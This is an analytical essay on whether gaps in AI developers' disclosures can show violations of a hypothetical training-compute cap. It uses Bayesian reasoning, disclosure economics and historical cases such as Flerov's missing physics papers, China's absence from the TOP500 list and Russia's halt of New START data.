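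To avoid both mistakes, an observer would have to keep dated copies of every framework and compare each model with the version that applied when its training started. Outsiders rarely know that date, but they could still record each change to a framework, with the company's stated reasons, and check whether other developers made similar changes at about the same time. A developer could also lower its promises before an agreement took effect so that nothing it did afterwards counted as a departure. Dated copies would at least show when it had done so.

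## When does withholding information tell an outsider anything?

Between a fifth and a half of compliant developers probably disclose less than expected in a given year, so an observer needs a way to decide how much weight to give another refusal. Intelligence analysts have the same problem with ambiguous reports about foreign armies, and some have used a rule from probability theory to deal with it. Economists have studied the related question of when a seller with nothing to hide will disclose information, which matters here because silence is most revealing when honest parties have strong reasons to talk.

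### How much should one refusal count?

Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes research at the CIA, where he was an analyst, on whether the rule could improve warnings of war. Bayes' theorem is simplest when it is written in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A 5% chance that a developer is violating an agreement equals odds of 1 to 19. In Zlotnick's example, a foreign power moves troops to a border. If it is twice as likely to do this when war is imminent as when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the move doubles the odds of war.

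In the CIA's trial, analysts estimated only the likelihood ratio for each new report, and a computer did the multiplication. To find the ratio, an analyst estimates how likely the report would be if each hypothesis were true, then divides one estimate by the other. When a developer won't answer a question, the ratio is how often violators would refuse divided by how often compliant developers would. The second estimate is easy to forget because a violator's refusal makes a much more compelling story.

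Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, applies the same idea without requiring numbers. He argues that evidence consistent with every hypothesis has no diagnostic value, meaning that it doesn't help an analyst choose between them. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out his procedure. The analyst draws a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, deletes evidence with no diagnostic value, and then tries to disprove the hypotheses instead of looking for support. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, says Heuer's work is still widely influential among analysts.

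A company might refuse to publish its training compute because it had broken a cap, because it was protecting a trade secret, or because its lawyers rejected every request. An analyst following Heuer would cross the refusal out of a grid of evidence and hypotheses, since it fits all three explanations and so doesn't help choose between them.

### Four signs with invented numbers

Suppose 5% of 2,000 developers are violating an agreement, so there are 100 violators and 1,900 compliant developers. The table shows how many in each group display a suspicious sign, and what an observer should believe about a developer with or without the sign. All the rates are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

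| Sign | Violators who show it | Compliant developers who show it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of violation if the sign is present | Chance of violation if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes no compute figure | 99 (99%) | 1,805 (95%) | 1.04 | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Misses its own disclosure schedule | 40 (40%) | 380 (20%) | 2 | 9.5% | 3.8% |
| Refuses a cheap confidential check | 60 (60%) | 57 (3%) | 20 | 51% | 2.1% |
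| Refuses the same check when refusals are common | 60 (60%) | 380 (20%) | 3 | 14% | 2.6% |

Almost every violator withholds its compute figure, but so does almost every other developer, so learning that a developer has withheld it raises the estimated chance of violation only from 5% to 5.2%. Violators are twice as likely to miss a schedule, but compliant developers outnumber them so heavily that they account for 380 of the 420 developers that miss one.

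The confidential check is different because very few compliant developers have a reason to refuse it. Only 117 developers refuse, of whom 60 are violators and 57 have done nothing prohibited, so a refusal would justify a closer look but not a verdict. In the last row, the violators behave the same but a fifth of compliant developers refuse, which lowers the chance that a refuser is a violator from 51% to 14%.

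The false-alarm rate therefore limits how strong any sign can be as evidence. Even if every violator showed the sign, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 divided by the false-alarm rate. If 20% of compliant developers show a sign, the ratio is at most 5, and an observer who starts with a 5% probability of a violation cannot get above 21% on that sign alone. To get past 50%, the observer needs a sign that fewer than about 5.3% of compliant developers show. None of the measured rates for late, missing or thinner disclosures was close to that low.

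A sign can also count in a developer's favour. If half of compliant developers missed their schedules and only 40% of violators did, an outsider who saw a missed schedule should think a violation slightly less likely. The rates could differ in this way if violators took extra care to be punctual.

The last column shows that openness can be informative even when secrecy isn't. In this example, a developer that publishes its compute figure is very probably compliant, because only one violator in a hundred publishes, while one compliant developer in twenty does. This inference assumes that violators can't publish a false figure. It also applies to few developers, since only 96 of the 2,000 publish anything.

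The 5% starting estimate matters too, and nobody can measure it, because there is no agreement to violate. An observer who started at 1% would reach only 17% after a refused check, while one who started at 20% would reach 83%. Zlotnick accepts that some starting estimate is unavoidable. Critics of the method complained that analysts would disagree about the numbers, and its defenders replied that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, only less visibly. That reply is fair, but it doesn't make the numbers any better. Two governments can still use the arithmetic to find out whether they disagree about how suspicious the developer already was or about how often innocent developers refuse.

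### Why silence ought to disappear

The third row is based on the assumption that only 3% of compliant developers would refuse a check that would burden them little. A well-known result in economics suggests that, under certain conditions, none of them would refuse.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but can't lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller therefore gains nothing by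 being vague and might as well state the true number.

Smith illustrates this process in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. At first, only those with 3.8 or more tell employers their average. The silent students then average 2.9, and employers assume that figure for each of them, so every student above 2.9 does better by disclosing. Once they do, the average among the silent students falls to 2.45, and everyone above 2.45 discloses as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only students with a 2.0 average have no reason to disclose.

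Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion in a simple model of a salesman who chooses which verifiable facts to give a buyer. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. But if the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman can report the most favourable ones and leave out the rest. Milgrom calls such encounters "persuasion games" and mentions a regulated firm dealing with its regulator as another example, so similar reasoning could apply to inspections.

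Suppose an agreement capped training runs and inspectors could confirm any compute figure at no cost. The developers furthest below the cap would disclose first, to avoid being mistaken for violators. Those still silent would then look worse on average, so the next group would disclose, and so on. In the end, only developers over the cap would have any reason to stay silent, so a refusal to disclose would be nearly conclusive evidence of a violation.

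By Grossman's logic, partial answers would also reveal information. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gave only an upper bound, 10^26 operations, for most of the company's 2026 models. An observer would conclude that the largest of those models came just under that bound, since otherwise McCandlish could have given a lower one.

That conclusion would be rash, and so would treating the industry's present silence as evidence of wrongdoing. Without an international cap, frontier developers gain little by proving that a compute figure is low. Their silence doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem is about people trying to persuade somebody.

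The theorem also depends on strict conditions. Grossman assumes that the seller's statements are true, that buyers can check them afterwards for almost nothing, and that buyers know the seller has the information. Milgrom points out that a buyer who can detect any withholding can in effect verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." Withholding would be hard to detect under a compute cap. A developer might be able to prove that a particular run took 5 × 10^23 operations, but to prove that it had no other runs, it would have to account for every chip it could use.

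### When disclosure has a cost

Much of the later research is about why companies keep quiet even though investors assume the worst. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia 2001) surveys this work, including Verrecchia's own 1983 model, in which disclosure costs the company something, such as the sales it loses when competitors read the figures.

The mathematics is short if a company's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and investors pay exactly what they expect the company to be worth. Call the cost of disclosure c. The best companies disclose and the rest stay silent, with the dividing line at some quality T. A company exactly on that line must do equally well either way. If it discloses, it gets T − c. If it stays silent, investors value it at the average for all silent companies, which is T/2. Setting the two equal gives

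T − c = T/2, and therefore T = 2c.

If disclosure costs 0.1, companies with a quality below 0.2 stay silent, and investors value each of them at 0.1. Silence is still very bad news, since the average for all companies is 0.5. If the cost is 0.4, companies below 0.8 stay silent and investors value them at 0.4, so silence is only mildly bad news. Once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody discloses, because even a perfect company would be worth only 0.5 after paying it, and investors would value the company at 0.5 if it stayed silent. Silence is then what Milgrom calls a neutral signal, one that is equally likely whatever the truth, so investors learn nothing from it.

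Whether a cost of one half is large depends on the benefit of being believed. A frontier developer that publishes a compute figure today gains some goodwill and perhaps a point in an index, so a fairly small competitive cost is enough to outweigh the benefit. The same developer might publish the figure if silence could lead to sanctions.

Disclosure also harms a company less when the information is older or fewer people see it. Verrecchia suggests that a company may delay disclosure because information loses competitive value over time. Refusals to disclose information about old models should therefore be more informative than refusals about new ones. Refusals to share information confidentially should likewise be more informative than refusals to publish it, which is why the third row of the table could be so revealing.

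Smith mentions the common criticism that the 1983 model makes the cost the same for every company. In some later models, very good news attracts competitors, and in one of these a company discloses only moderate results, hiding both the worst and the best. Training compute could work this way. A developer that reached the frontier with unusually little computation would have the best evidence of compliance, but also the most valuable methods for rivals to copy. It could therefore be among the developers most determined to keep their compute figures secret.

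These models explain why silence happens better than they predict how much there will be. Verrecchia warns that their results depend heavily on their assumptions. In his own model, companies usually disclose more when insiders know much more than investors do, while other equally sensible models predict the opposite. The threshold of one half comes from assuming that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it should not be applied to AI developers.

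### When there is nothing to show

Some companies stay silent because they have no information to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Ronald Dye, 1985) examines why managers might withhold information that competitors couldn't use. One reason is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. Managers with bad news can then keep quiet and hope investors will think they have nothing to disclose.

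Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a quarter of companies have no evidence of their own quality. Solving Smith's version of the model with these numbers shows that informed companies in the worst third stay silent. Half of all companies are then silent, and half of those have no evidence. Investors value a silent company at one third, which is below average but far above zero. If more companies lacked evidence, informed companies could hide more bad news by staying silent.

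Real companies may be uninformed more often than that. *How often do managers withhold information?*, by Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic, fits a model of this kind to managers' voluntary annual earnings forecasts. It estimates that managers who had information withheld it 17% of the time, and that managers who stayed silent had information only 24% of the time, so most silent managers were not withholding anything.

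Those figures don't carry over directly to training compute. A manager may have no useful forecast of next year's earnings, but a developer that has just spent months on a training run ought to know roughly how many chips it used and for how long, so ignorance would be a poor excuse for withholding the total. Smith says that when a company clearly has the information, the cost of disclosure is a likelier explanation for its silence.

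A developer has a good excuse for not disclosing information it doesn't have. A developer that never ran a test has no result to publish, and OpenAI couldn't have disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face before its staff discovered it. Until inspectors have a reliable way to rule out hidden training runs, even compliant developers will be unable to prove that they have none. If inspectors asked for such proof, violators and compliant developers would both fail to produce it, so inspectors couldn't use the failure to tell them apart.

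Smith adds that a manager who doesn't care about the share price has the same effect as one with no information, because investors can't tell the two apart. Similarly, a developer that refuses official questions on principle, as xAI's Supreme Court brief suggests xAI might, would make it harder for outsiders to tell which refusals hide violations.

### Are people sceptical enough of silence?

Unravelling also requires an audience that draws the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act on the disclosure or the lack of one. They also asked players what they believed, so they could compare each player's expectations with what happened.

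Suppose, for example, that the sender holds a whole number from 1 to 5 and earns more when the receiver guesses higher. A fully sceptical receiver treats silence as a 1, so every sender with a higher number discloses it. A trusting receiver assumes that a silent sender is average and guesses 3. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then earn more by staying silent, and the receiver's guess is double their true average of 1.5.

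In the experiment, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough when information was withheld, and the senders had in effect anticipated this.

An inspector is unlikely to get that kind of feedback. Only a few developers train frontier models, and the inspector might never find out which of the ones that refused a request were violators. Zlotnick describes the same difficulty in warning of war, where the status quo usually continues, so an agency has to follow many cases to see a few surprises it can learn from.

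In a simple game, silence mostly means bad news. Frontier developers also keep quiet because of competitors, lawsuits and cautious lawyers, so the experiment doesn't show that inspectors should simply be more suspicious. An inspector who ignored those reasons would make the opposite mistake from the receivers and accuse too many people. How sceptical an inspector should be depends on how much this developer would have lost by answering this question.

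### Comparing a developer with its peers and its past

Inspectors can't directly observe how burdensome disclosure would be for a developer, so they need to compare a refusal with what other developers disclose and with what that developer has disclosed before. Each comparison takes into account a different innocent explanation for the refusal.

Comparing a developer with its peers accounts for anything that affects the whole industry. If a court ruling makes it risky to describe training data, many developers will publish less at once, and an observer who looks at only one might think it has something new to hide. Researchers who study corporate disclosure also compare companies within the same industry. *An Empirical Assessment of Voluntary Disclosure Theory*, for example, uses ratings from committees that each cover a single industry.

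The peers have to be similar, though. Verrecchia warns against comparing the effects of disclosure on companies that make different products, because too many other things differ. For the same reason, IBM's openness about a small AI model for businesses is a poor standard for OpenAI. Even with well-chosen peers, this test can't distinguish a developer that has something to hide from one that has always been unusually private. A company that is private because its founder dislikes answering questions will fail the test every year, regardless of what it is training.

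Comparing a developer with its own past allows for that kind of habit, because a habitually secretive company shows no change. Disclosure does tend to be habitual. Smith describes a model in which a company that has information one year is likely to have it the next, so its disclosures in different years resemble each other. A break in the pattern is therefore worth noticing. But this comparison can't detect an industry-wide cause, so it would flag every developer after the court ruling.

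A company's history also becomes less useful with age. Zlotnick points out that an assurance about a government's policy in January is weaker evidence of its policy in February, because governments change their minds. A developer that has replaced its leadership or stopped giving away its models may no longer follow its old habits.

The two comparisons work better together. An observer can look for a developer that has started withholding something its peers still disclose. Economists judge the effect of a new policy the same way, by comparing the change in a place that adopted it with the change in similar places that did not.

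The example of 2,000 invented developers shows how much this helps. In it, 40% of violators and 20% of compliant developers missed their own disclosure schedules. Suppose the developers belong to many separate peer groups, and some outside event made 15% of all developers fall behind at the same time as their peers. The others that missed their schedules fell behind alone.

| What happened | Violators | Compliant developers | Likelihood ratio | Chance of violation |
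|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the schedule, for any reason | 40 | 380 | 2 | 9.5% |
| Missed it along with its peers | 15 | 285 | 1 | 5% |
| Missed it while its peers did not | 25 | 95 | 5 | 21% |

Missing the schedule along with everyone else is not evidence of a violation. Counting these cases weakens the evidence from developers that fall behind alone, and excluding them raises the likelihood ratio from 2 to 5. But the stricter test catches only 25 of the 100 violators, compared with 40 for the looser one.

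The stricter, combined test still raises false alarms, because some innocent causes affect only one company. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute while IBM and Writer were publishing theirs, so it would have failed the test even though its last known figure was low. A lawsuit, a takeover or a planned share sale can also make a single developer change what it discloses. Before drawing any conclusion, an observer should check whether such an event happened shortly before the change.

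Both comparisons also require some disclosure. If neither a developer nor its peers have ever published a figure, the combined test cannot be applied. This is currently the case for total training compute at the frontier.

### Several departures with one cause

An observer who has found one departure will probably look for more, but departures that share a cause should not be counted as independent evidence. Suppose a developer faces a large copyright lawsuit in March. By the summer it has stopped giving the size of its training data, removed an old description of its sources, ended a research partnership with a university and published a system card late. The lawsuit may have led to all four changes. If each is twice as likely for a violator as for a compliant developer, treating them as independent would multiply the odds of violation by 16, raising the probability from 5% to 46%.

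That calculation is wrong if the company's lawyers ordered all four changes in response to the lawsuit, because the observer has then seen four effects of one decision. If a developer that makes one of these changes always makes the other three, the likelihood ratio for all four together is still 2, and the chance of violation is 9.5%.

Zlotnick calls this problem nonindependence and illustrates it with another example about troops. A large country threatens a small neighbour, issues shrill propaganda, puts its forces on alert and finally moves troops to the border. After the earlier threats, the troop movement adds little evidence of an invasion. A country that doesn't mean to invade could be applying heavy pressure or leaving its neighbour alone, and the threats have already ruled out the second possibility. A country applying heavy pressure would probably move its troops too, so the movement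 is almost as likely without an invasion as with one, and the ratio is close to 1.

Some compliant developers are running normally, and others are dealing with a lawsuit or a reorganisation. When a compliant developer first departs from normal practice, it becomes more likely that it is in the second group. Further departures are then much less surprising, so each should add less to the observer's suspicion than the last.

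Pieces of evidence can be independent under one hypothesis but not under the other, as Zlotnick notes. Suppose that violators make each of the four changes independently, 40% of the time, while 20% of compliant developers face a lawsuit and make all four. Only 2.6% of violators would then make all four. An observer who saw all four changes should become less suspicious and conclude that the developer was probably dealing with a lawsuit.

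An outsider can avoid double counting by checking whether the explanation for earlier departures would also have produced each new one. A copyright suit explains silence about data, but not a refusal to give an inspector a compute total in confidence. If only 3% of compliant developers facing such a suit would refuse that request, compared with 60% of violators, the refusal has a separate likelihood ratio of 20. Combined with a ratio of 2 for the other four changes, it would bring the chance of violation to 68%. But if the suit had made lawyers so nervous that 20% of compliant developers refused every request, the ratio for the refusal would be only 3 and the chance of violation would be 24%.

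## Has a change in disclosure ever revealed a hidden programme?

No training limit has ever existed, so nobody knows how often a developer that broke one would become more secretive. The nearest evidence comes from other fields where outsiders noticed that information was missing. A Soviet physicist noticed gaps in Western journals in 1942, supercomputer specialists noticed that China's best machines were absent from a public ranking, and American officials stopped receiving Russian nuclear data in 2023. Many governments also fail to file the yearly declarations expected under the ban on biological weapons.

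### Flerov and the missing physics papers

After German chemists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, physicists in several countries raced to publish on it. They had always held back unfinished results so that rivals couldn't use a hint to make the next discovery first. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in the United States, began urging colleagues to keep fission results secret for a different reason, that they might lead to a bomb. Few agreed at first, but by 1942 American and British physicists had largely stopped publishing on the subject.

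The physicist Georgy Flerov had discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that in 1942, while serving as an officer, he came across recent foreign journals and saw that they no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and that their governments had classified the research. The Nuclear Museum lists letters he wrote that year to Stalin and to the physicist Igor Kurchatov.

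He was right about the United States and Britain. But Wikipedia's *Georgy Flerov* mentions that in his April 1942 letter to Stalin he also pointed to silence in Germany, whose military fission research never came close to producing a bomb. He could not have told from the missing papers which country had the serious programme.

Much of the silence also had an innocent explanation. According to a wartime item in Time, American scientific bodies openly announced voluntary censorship of all US scientific publications, in case data of indirect military significance reached the enemy. So little unclassified research was left that *The Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, went from two issues a month to one. A drop in fission papers would therefore have been likely even without a bomb project. Flerov's inference required that papers on a subject as exciting as fission had disappeared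 while those on other physics had only become fewer. He knew the field well enough to judge that, but most readers of the same journals would not have.

Soviet spies had discovered the Western bomb project before Flerov wrote his famous letter. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, says that soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, intelligence sources revealed massive British and American efforts to build a fission weapon. Soviet leaders had assumed that such a weapon was far off, and the reports made them take more interest in their own nuclear scientists. The spies could describe the scale and purpose of the work, which Flerov could only guess at from the absence of published papers. Even Scientific Russia's admiring account links his recall from the front in 1943 to intelligence that confirmed the Western project.

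Soviet scientists also didn't need the silence in the journals to make their case. In February 1941, Maslov was already making a final attempt to persuade the leadership to start a military nuclear programme, against the advice of leading Moscow scientists (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Flerov's letter probably added some weight, but espionage had largely made the case. It seems very unlikely that Stalin would have diverted resources from a desperate war because journal articles were missing.

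### China's missing supercomputers

The TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November. Operators voluntarily run a standard calculation, the Linpack benchmark, and submit the result. Chinese institutions used to be keen to take part. China held first place on 11 of the 20 lists from 2010 to 2019, according to *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022). The list's co-founder, Jack Dongarra, recalls in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* that countries treated a place in the top ten as a trophy.

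Then the best Chinese machines stopped appearing on the list, although accounts differ on when. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says that China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021. The Express Tribune (2026) says that Chinese submissions ended in 2023, while insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) gives 2017. That was the last year before 2026 in which a Chinese machine led the list, so it is probably too early for the withdrawal itself. The 2021 and 2023 dates may both be right if operators held back their flagship machines first and stopped submitting smaller ones later. An observer at the time would have had trouble saying when the change began, even though it looks sharp in hindsight.

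Specialists suspected that China had built exascale machines, which can perform at least 10^18 operations per second, before anyone else. They had much more evidence than an absence from a list. Chinese state media had reported three exascale prototypes in 2018. In October 2021 the trade publication The Next Platform, citing an unnamed source, reported that two full machines had passed that speed. Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* says David Kahaner, who runs an organisation that follows Asian technology, gave further details at a conference soon afterwards, some of which matched peer-reviewed papers.

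Chinese scientists had been writing openly about the machines. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) describes a simulation of a quantum circuit on "a new Sunway supercomputer" that had never appeared on the TOP500. Tom's Hardware notes that this machine's line, known as OceanLight, and its rival Tianhe-3 both featured in papers for a supercomputing award, the Gordon Bell Prize. China had therefore not hidden the machines' existence, but it had withheld their benchmark scores, so outsiders had no confirmed measure of their speed. In 2022 Dongarra said he had received no benchmark runs from either machine, according to South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*.

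The silence did coincide with hidden capability, but China was free to build fast computers and had a lawful reason not to advertise them. The Next Platform's *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* reports that both machines ran the benchmark in March 2021. In April the US government added Chinese chip designers and supercomputing centres to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. A record-breaking score could have invited more restrictions. Chinese researchers told Dongarra that they weren't permitted to submit. South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* quotes a Chinese state-linked newspaper that partly blamed the risk of sanctions.

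The Next Platform also considered a less flattering motive. America's Frontier machine was about to appear with a slightly higher expected score, so China may have preferred to let word get out that it was first without publishing a score that Frontier would soon beat. An outsider could not have told from the list whether China withheld its score for fear of sanctions or for fear of coming second.

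China's return to the TOP500 list in June 2026 fits the sanctions explanation fairly well. LineShine, a previously unlisted machine in Shenzhen, entered in first place at 2.198 exaflops, or 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second (full results in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). Tom's Hardware points out that its design is entirely Chinese, so Washington has no foreign parts to cut off. The explanation isn't conclusive, because OceanLight also used Chinese-designed processors and still stayed off the list. Addison Snell, head of a supercomputing research firm, said the submission surprised him but the speed did not.

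LineShine also gives a sense of how quickly an unlisted machine could reach a compute cap. On a benchmark that approximates the arithmetic of AI training, it reached 7.92 exaflops. At that rate it would perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, in about 35 hours. Real training would be slower, but even at a quarter of that speed it would take less than a week.

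China was disclosing slightly more about its supercomputers in November than in June, although its number of entries on the TOP500 list fell, so the count was a misleading measure of its openness. It had 30 systems on the June list, according to Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and 18 in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) describes a new entry from China Telecom, built with Chinese processors and accelerators. The slowest machine on the November list was 7.3% faster than the slowest in June, so older Chinese systems had probably just become too slow to make the list.

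Most large AI computers aren't on the list. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told reporters that LineShine wouldn't make the top five if the big American cloud companies submitted their systems. Unlike China, those companies had never made a habit of submitting them, and their absence has attracted far less suspicion than China's, even though their machines are more relevant to AI.

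### Russia's missing warhead data

Nuclear arms control is a clearer test, because the New START treaty made disclosure compulsory. From 2018 it limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Both sides had to exchange detailed data twice a year and notify each other when they moved missiles or changed their status. By 1 February 2023 they had exchanged 25,449 notifications and completed 42 data exchanges, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

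Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* reports that the two countries exchanged their data as usual on 1 March 2022, a few days after Russia invaded Ukraine. When Russia stopped sending both data and notifications on 28 February 2023, nobody could have mistaken this for a delay, because President Putin had announced that month that Russia was suspending its participation.

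Russia gave political reasons, accusing the United States of seeking its "strategic defeat" in Ukraine and complaining that British and French nuclear weapons fell outside the treaty. It also promised to stay within the warhead limit. A government secretly adding warheads would have had an obvious motive to say the same things, but so would one that wanted to punish the United States without starting an arms race.

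The US State Department had to report to Congress on what this meant, and it considered separately whether Russia had broken its duty to share information and whether Russia had too many warheads.

| Period | What Russia was withholding | Duty to share or cooperate | Warhead limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Inspections and meetings | Violated | Compliance through the year uncertain, but probably under the limit at its end |
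| To July 2023 | The same, plus data and notifications | Violated | No significant activity above the limits |
| 2024 | The same | Violated | No large excess, but possibly a small one for part of the year |

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covers 2024, contains separate findings of noncompliance for the missing notifications and data updates. The department could make these findings without knowing how many warheads Russia had, because Russia owed the information by a fixed date and had not sent it, and the department considered Russia's suspension of the treaty legally invalid.

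On the warhead limit, the department found only a "serious compliance concern". It was highly confident that Russia had not gone far over the limit, but thought that Russia had probably been close to it for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly at times. Russia last declared its count for September 2022, when it had 1,549 warheads, one below the maximum. Many Russian missiles carry several warheads, so a single missile returning to service could have put the country over. If the last declared figure had been 1,200, the same silence would have been much less worrying.

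Officials treated the missing data as a loss of information that left them less sure either way, not as a sign of guilt. Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* quotes the State Department's 2023 warning that its confidence would diminish over time if Russia kept ignoring the verification rules. Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* notes the same distinction in the report for 2022, which Congress received before the data exchanges stopped.

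According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the suspicion of a small excess came from national technical means, which are a country's own satellites and other remote sensors, so it did not come from the silence either. Those sensors are good at spotting new missile silos but poor at counting the warheads inside a missile. The State Department conceded that even resumed inspections and data would not have removed all its uncertainty.

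The United States was also withholding information at the time. It refused to send its own data update in March 2023 and stopped sending notifications in June, describing both as lawful responses to Russia's conduct. An observer who treated a halt in notifications as evidence of extra warheads would have had to suspect both countries. But the United States still published its overall totals in May, including 1,419 deployed warheads (U.S. State Department, 2023). Russia did not publish even its warhead total, which could have calmed suspicion.

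Whether Russia ever exceeded the limit is still not publicly known. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and six days later Russian officials said they would keep to its central limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Because it is unknown whether Russia exceeded the limit, the case can't be counted as a success or a failure for inference from silence. It is still a good example of how to word a conclusion when a breach of duty is certain but the more important question is unresolved.

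A verification body that stopped receiving compute reports from a developer could follow the State Department's example. If the developer had last reported its largest run at 99% of the cap, the body would have reason to worry about a small excess. It would need chip records or other evidence to draw any conclusion about a large one.

### Biological declarations that never arrive

Russia's silence stood out because both countries had been sending data for 12 years, but silence is ordinary under the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons in any circumstances (United Nations, 2025), but it has no system of inspections. In 1986 the members agreed instead to submit yearly declarations about relevant laboratories and activities, known as confidence-building measures. According to CBW Events, which reports on the convention's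 meetings, the stated aim was to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions".

The declarations have done little to reduce suspicion of the countries that don't file them, because so many don't. In a typical year in the late 2010s, roughly 80 of about 180 members filed. CBW Events reports that the rate has risen steadily for about a decade, so more than half probably file now. In *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list other weaknesses, including doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate, and a shortage of people analysing them. The UN's *CBM statistics* page (UNODA, 2024) names the states that have filed, but the public can read a declaration only if the state that filed it agrees.

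Governments have mundane reasons for not filing declarations. A small country may have few relevant laboratories and nobody assigned to fill in the forms. CBW Events suggests that some may be put off because it isn't clear what the declarations achieve.

Suppose that four (an invented number) of 180 members had secret weapons programmes and that none of the four filed. If 80 members filed, the chance that any one of the 100 members that did not file had a programme would be 4%, compared with about 2% for all members. If 170 filed, the chance for each of the remaining ten would be 40%.

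Even that assumes a country with a secret programme would stay silent. The Soviet Union filed declarations from 1987 while running an enormous secret biological weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. If two of the four hypothetical violators filed to appear compliant, only two of the 100 silent countries, or 2%, would have programmes. That is slightly below the rate for the whole membership, so an observer should then be slightly less suspicious of a country that didn't file than of the average member.

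There is no well-known case in which a missing declaration led to the discovery of a secret biological weapons programme. A country that stopped filing after doing so every year for two decades would deserve more attention than one that never started, but an analyst would still want to check for an ordinary explanation, such as the retirement of the official who filled in the forms.

### What made some silences informative

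Flerov and the supercomputer specialists were right that something was being kept from them, and two conditions helped them see it. First, the people they were watching had an established habit of publishing. Physicists had published on fission for only about two years, but so heavily that it was obvious when they stopped, and China had been submitting machines to the supercomputer list for much longer. Second, the change was large, since a whole subject vanished from the journals and a country's best machines vanished from the list. Neither condition holds for the biological declarations. Both hold for New START, where they were enough to show that Russia had acted deliberately, but not that it was hiding warheads.

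Corroborating evidence probably mattered most. Stalin had reports from spies, and the supercomputer specialists had scientific papers and an unnamed source. In both cases, some of this evidence came before anyone drew conclusions from the silence, so it is hard to find a case where silence alone revealed a programme. A sudden silence is more useful for deciding where to investigate next than for predicting what the investigation will find.

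The innocent explanation also fitted some cases better than others. Wartime censorship explained why American journals had shrunk, but it explained less well why fission had disappeared from them altogether. Sanctions explained nearly everything about China's withdrawal, including its timing, so the withdrawal was poor evidence of anything worse than a wish to avoid more sanctions.

These cases also make silence look like a more reliable sign of a secret programme than it is, because people remember the silences that turned out to matter. Flerov has a museum biography because the bomb programme he suspected was real. If a Soviet chemist had warned Stalin in 1942 about a weapon that didn't exist, because American papers on some other subject had stopped appearing, historians would have had little reason to record it. Wartime science must have produced many such gaps, as researchers moved to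 other work or censors removed anything that might help the enemy. Nobody has counted them, so we don't know what share of sudden silences concealed a secret programme.

The same bias affects the search for examples. It is easy to find Flerov by looking for silence that revealed a secret, but there is no obvious way to search for the times when a journal, a company or a ministry stopped publishing and there was no secret behind it. Even the known failures, such as the unfiled biological declarations, are visible only because a United Nations office keeps a list.

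An observer of AI developers could avoid this problem by keeping records from the start. Each time a developer stopped publishing something, the observer would note the date and the likely explanations, with an estimated probability for each, then check a year or two later what had become known. Many entries would stay unresolved, as the Russian warhead count has. But OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing their loss curves only in late 2026, so an observer who started now could record that practice from its beginning and note the date if either company stopped.

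## Could a cheater hide by looking normal?

A developer that knew observers were recording every gap in its disclosures could avoid leaving any. It could publish its system cards on time, post its usual loss curve and answer the usual questions while training something prohibited. Flerov could learn from the Western journals only because physicists stopped publishing on fission, instead of publishing harmless papers about it.

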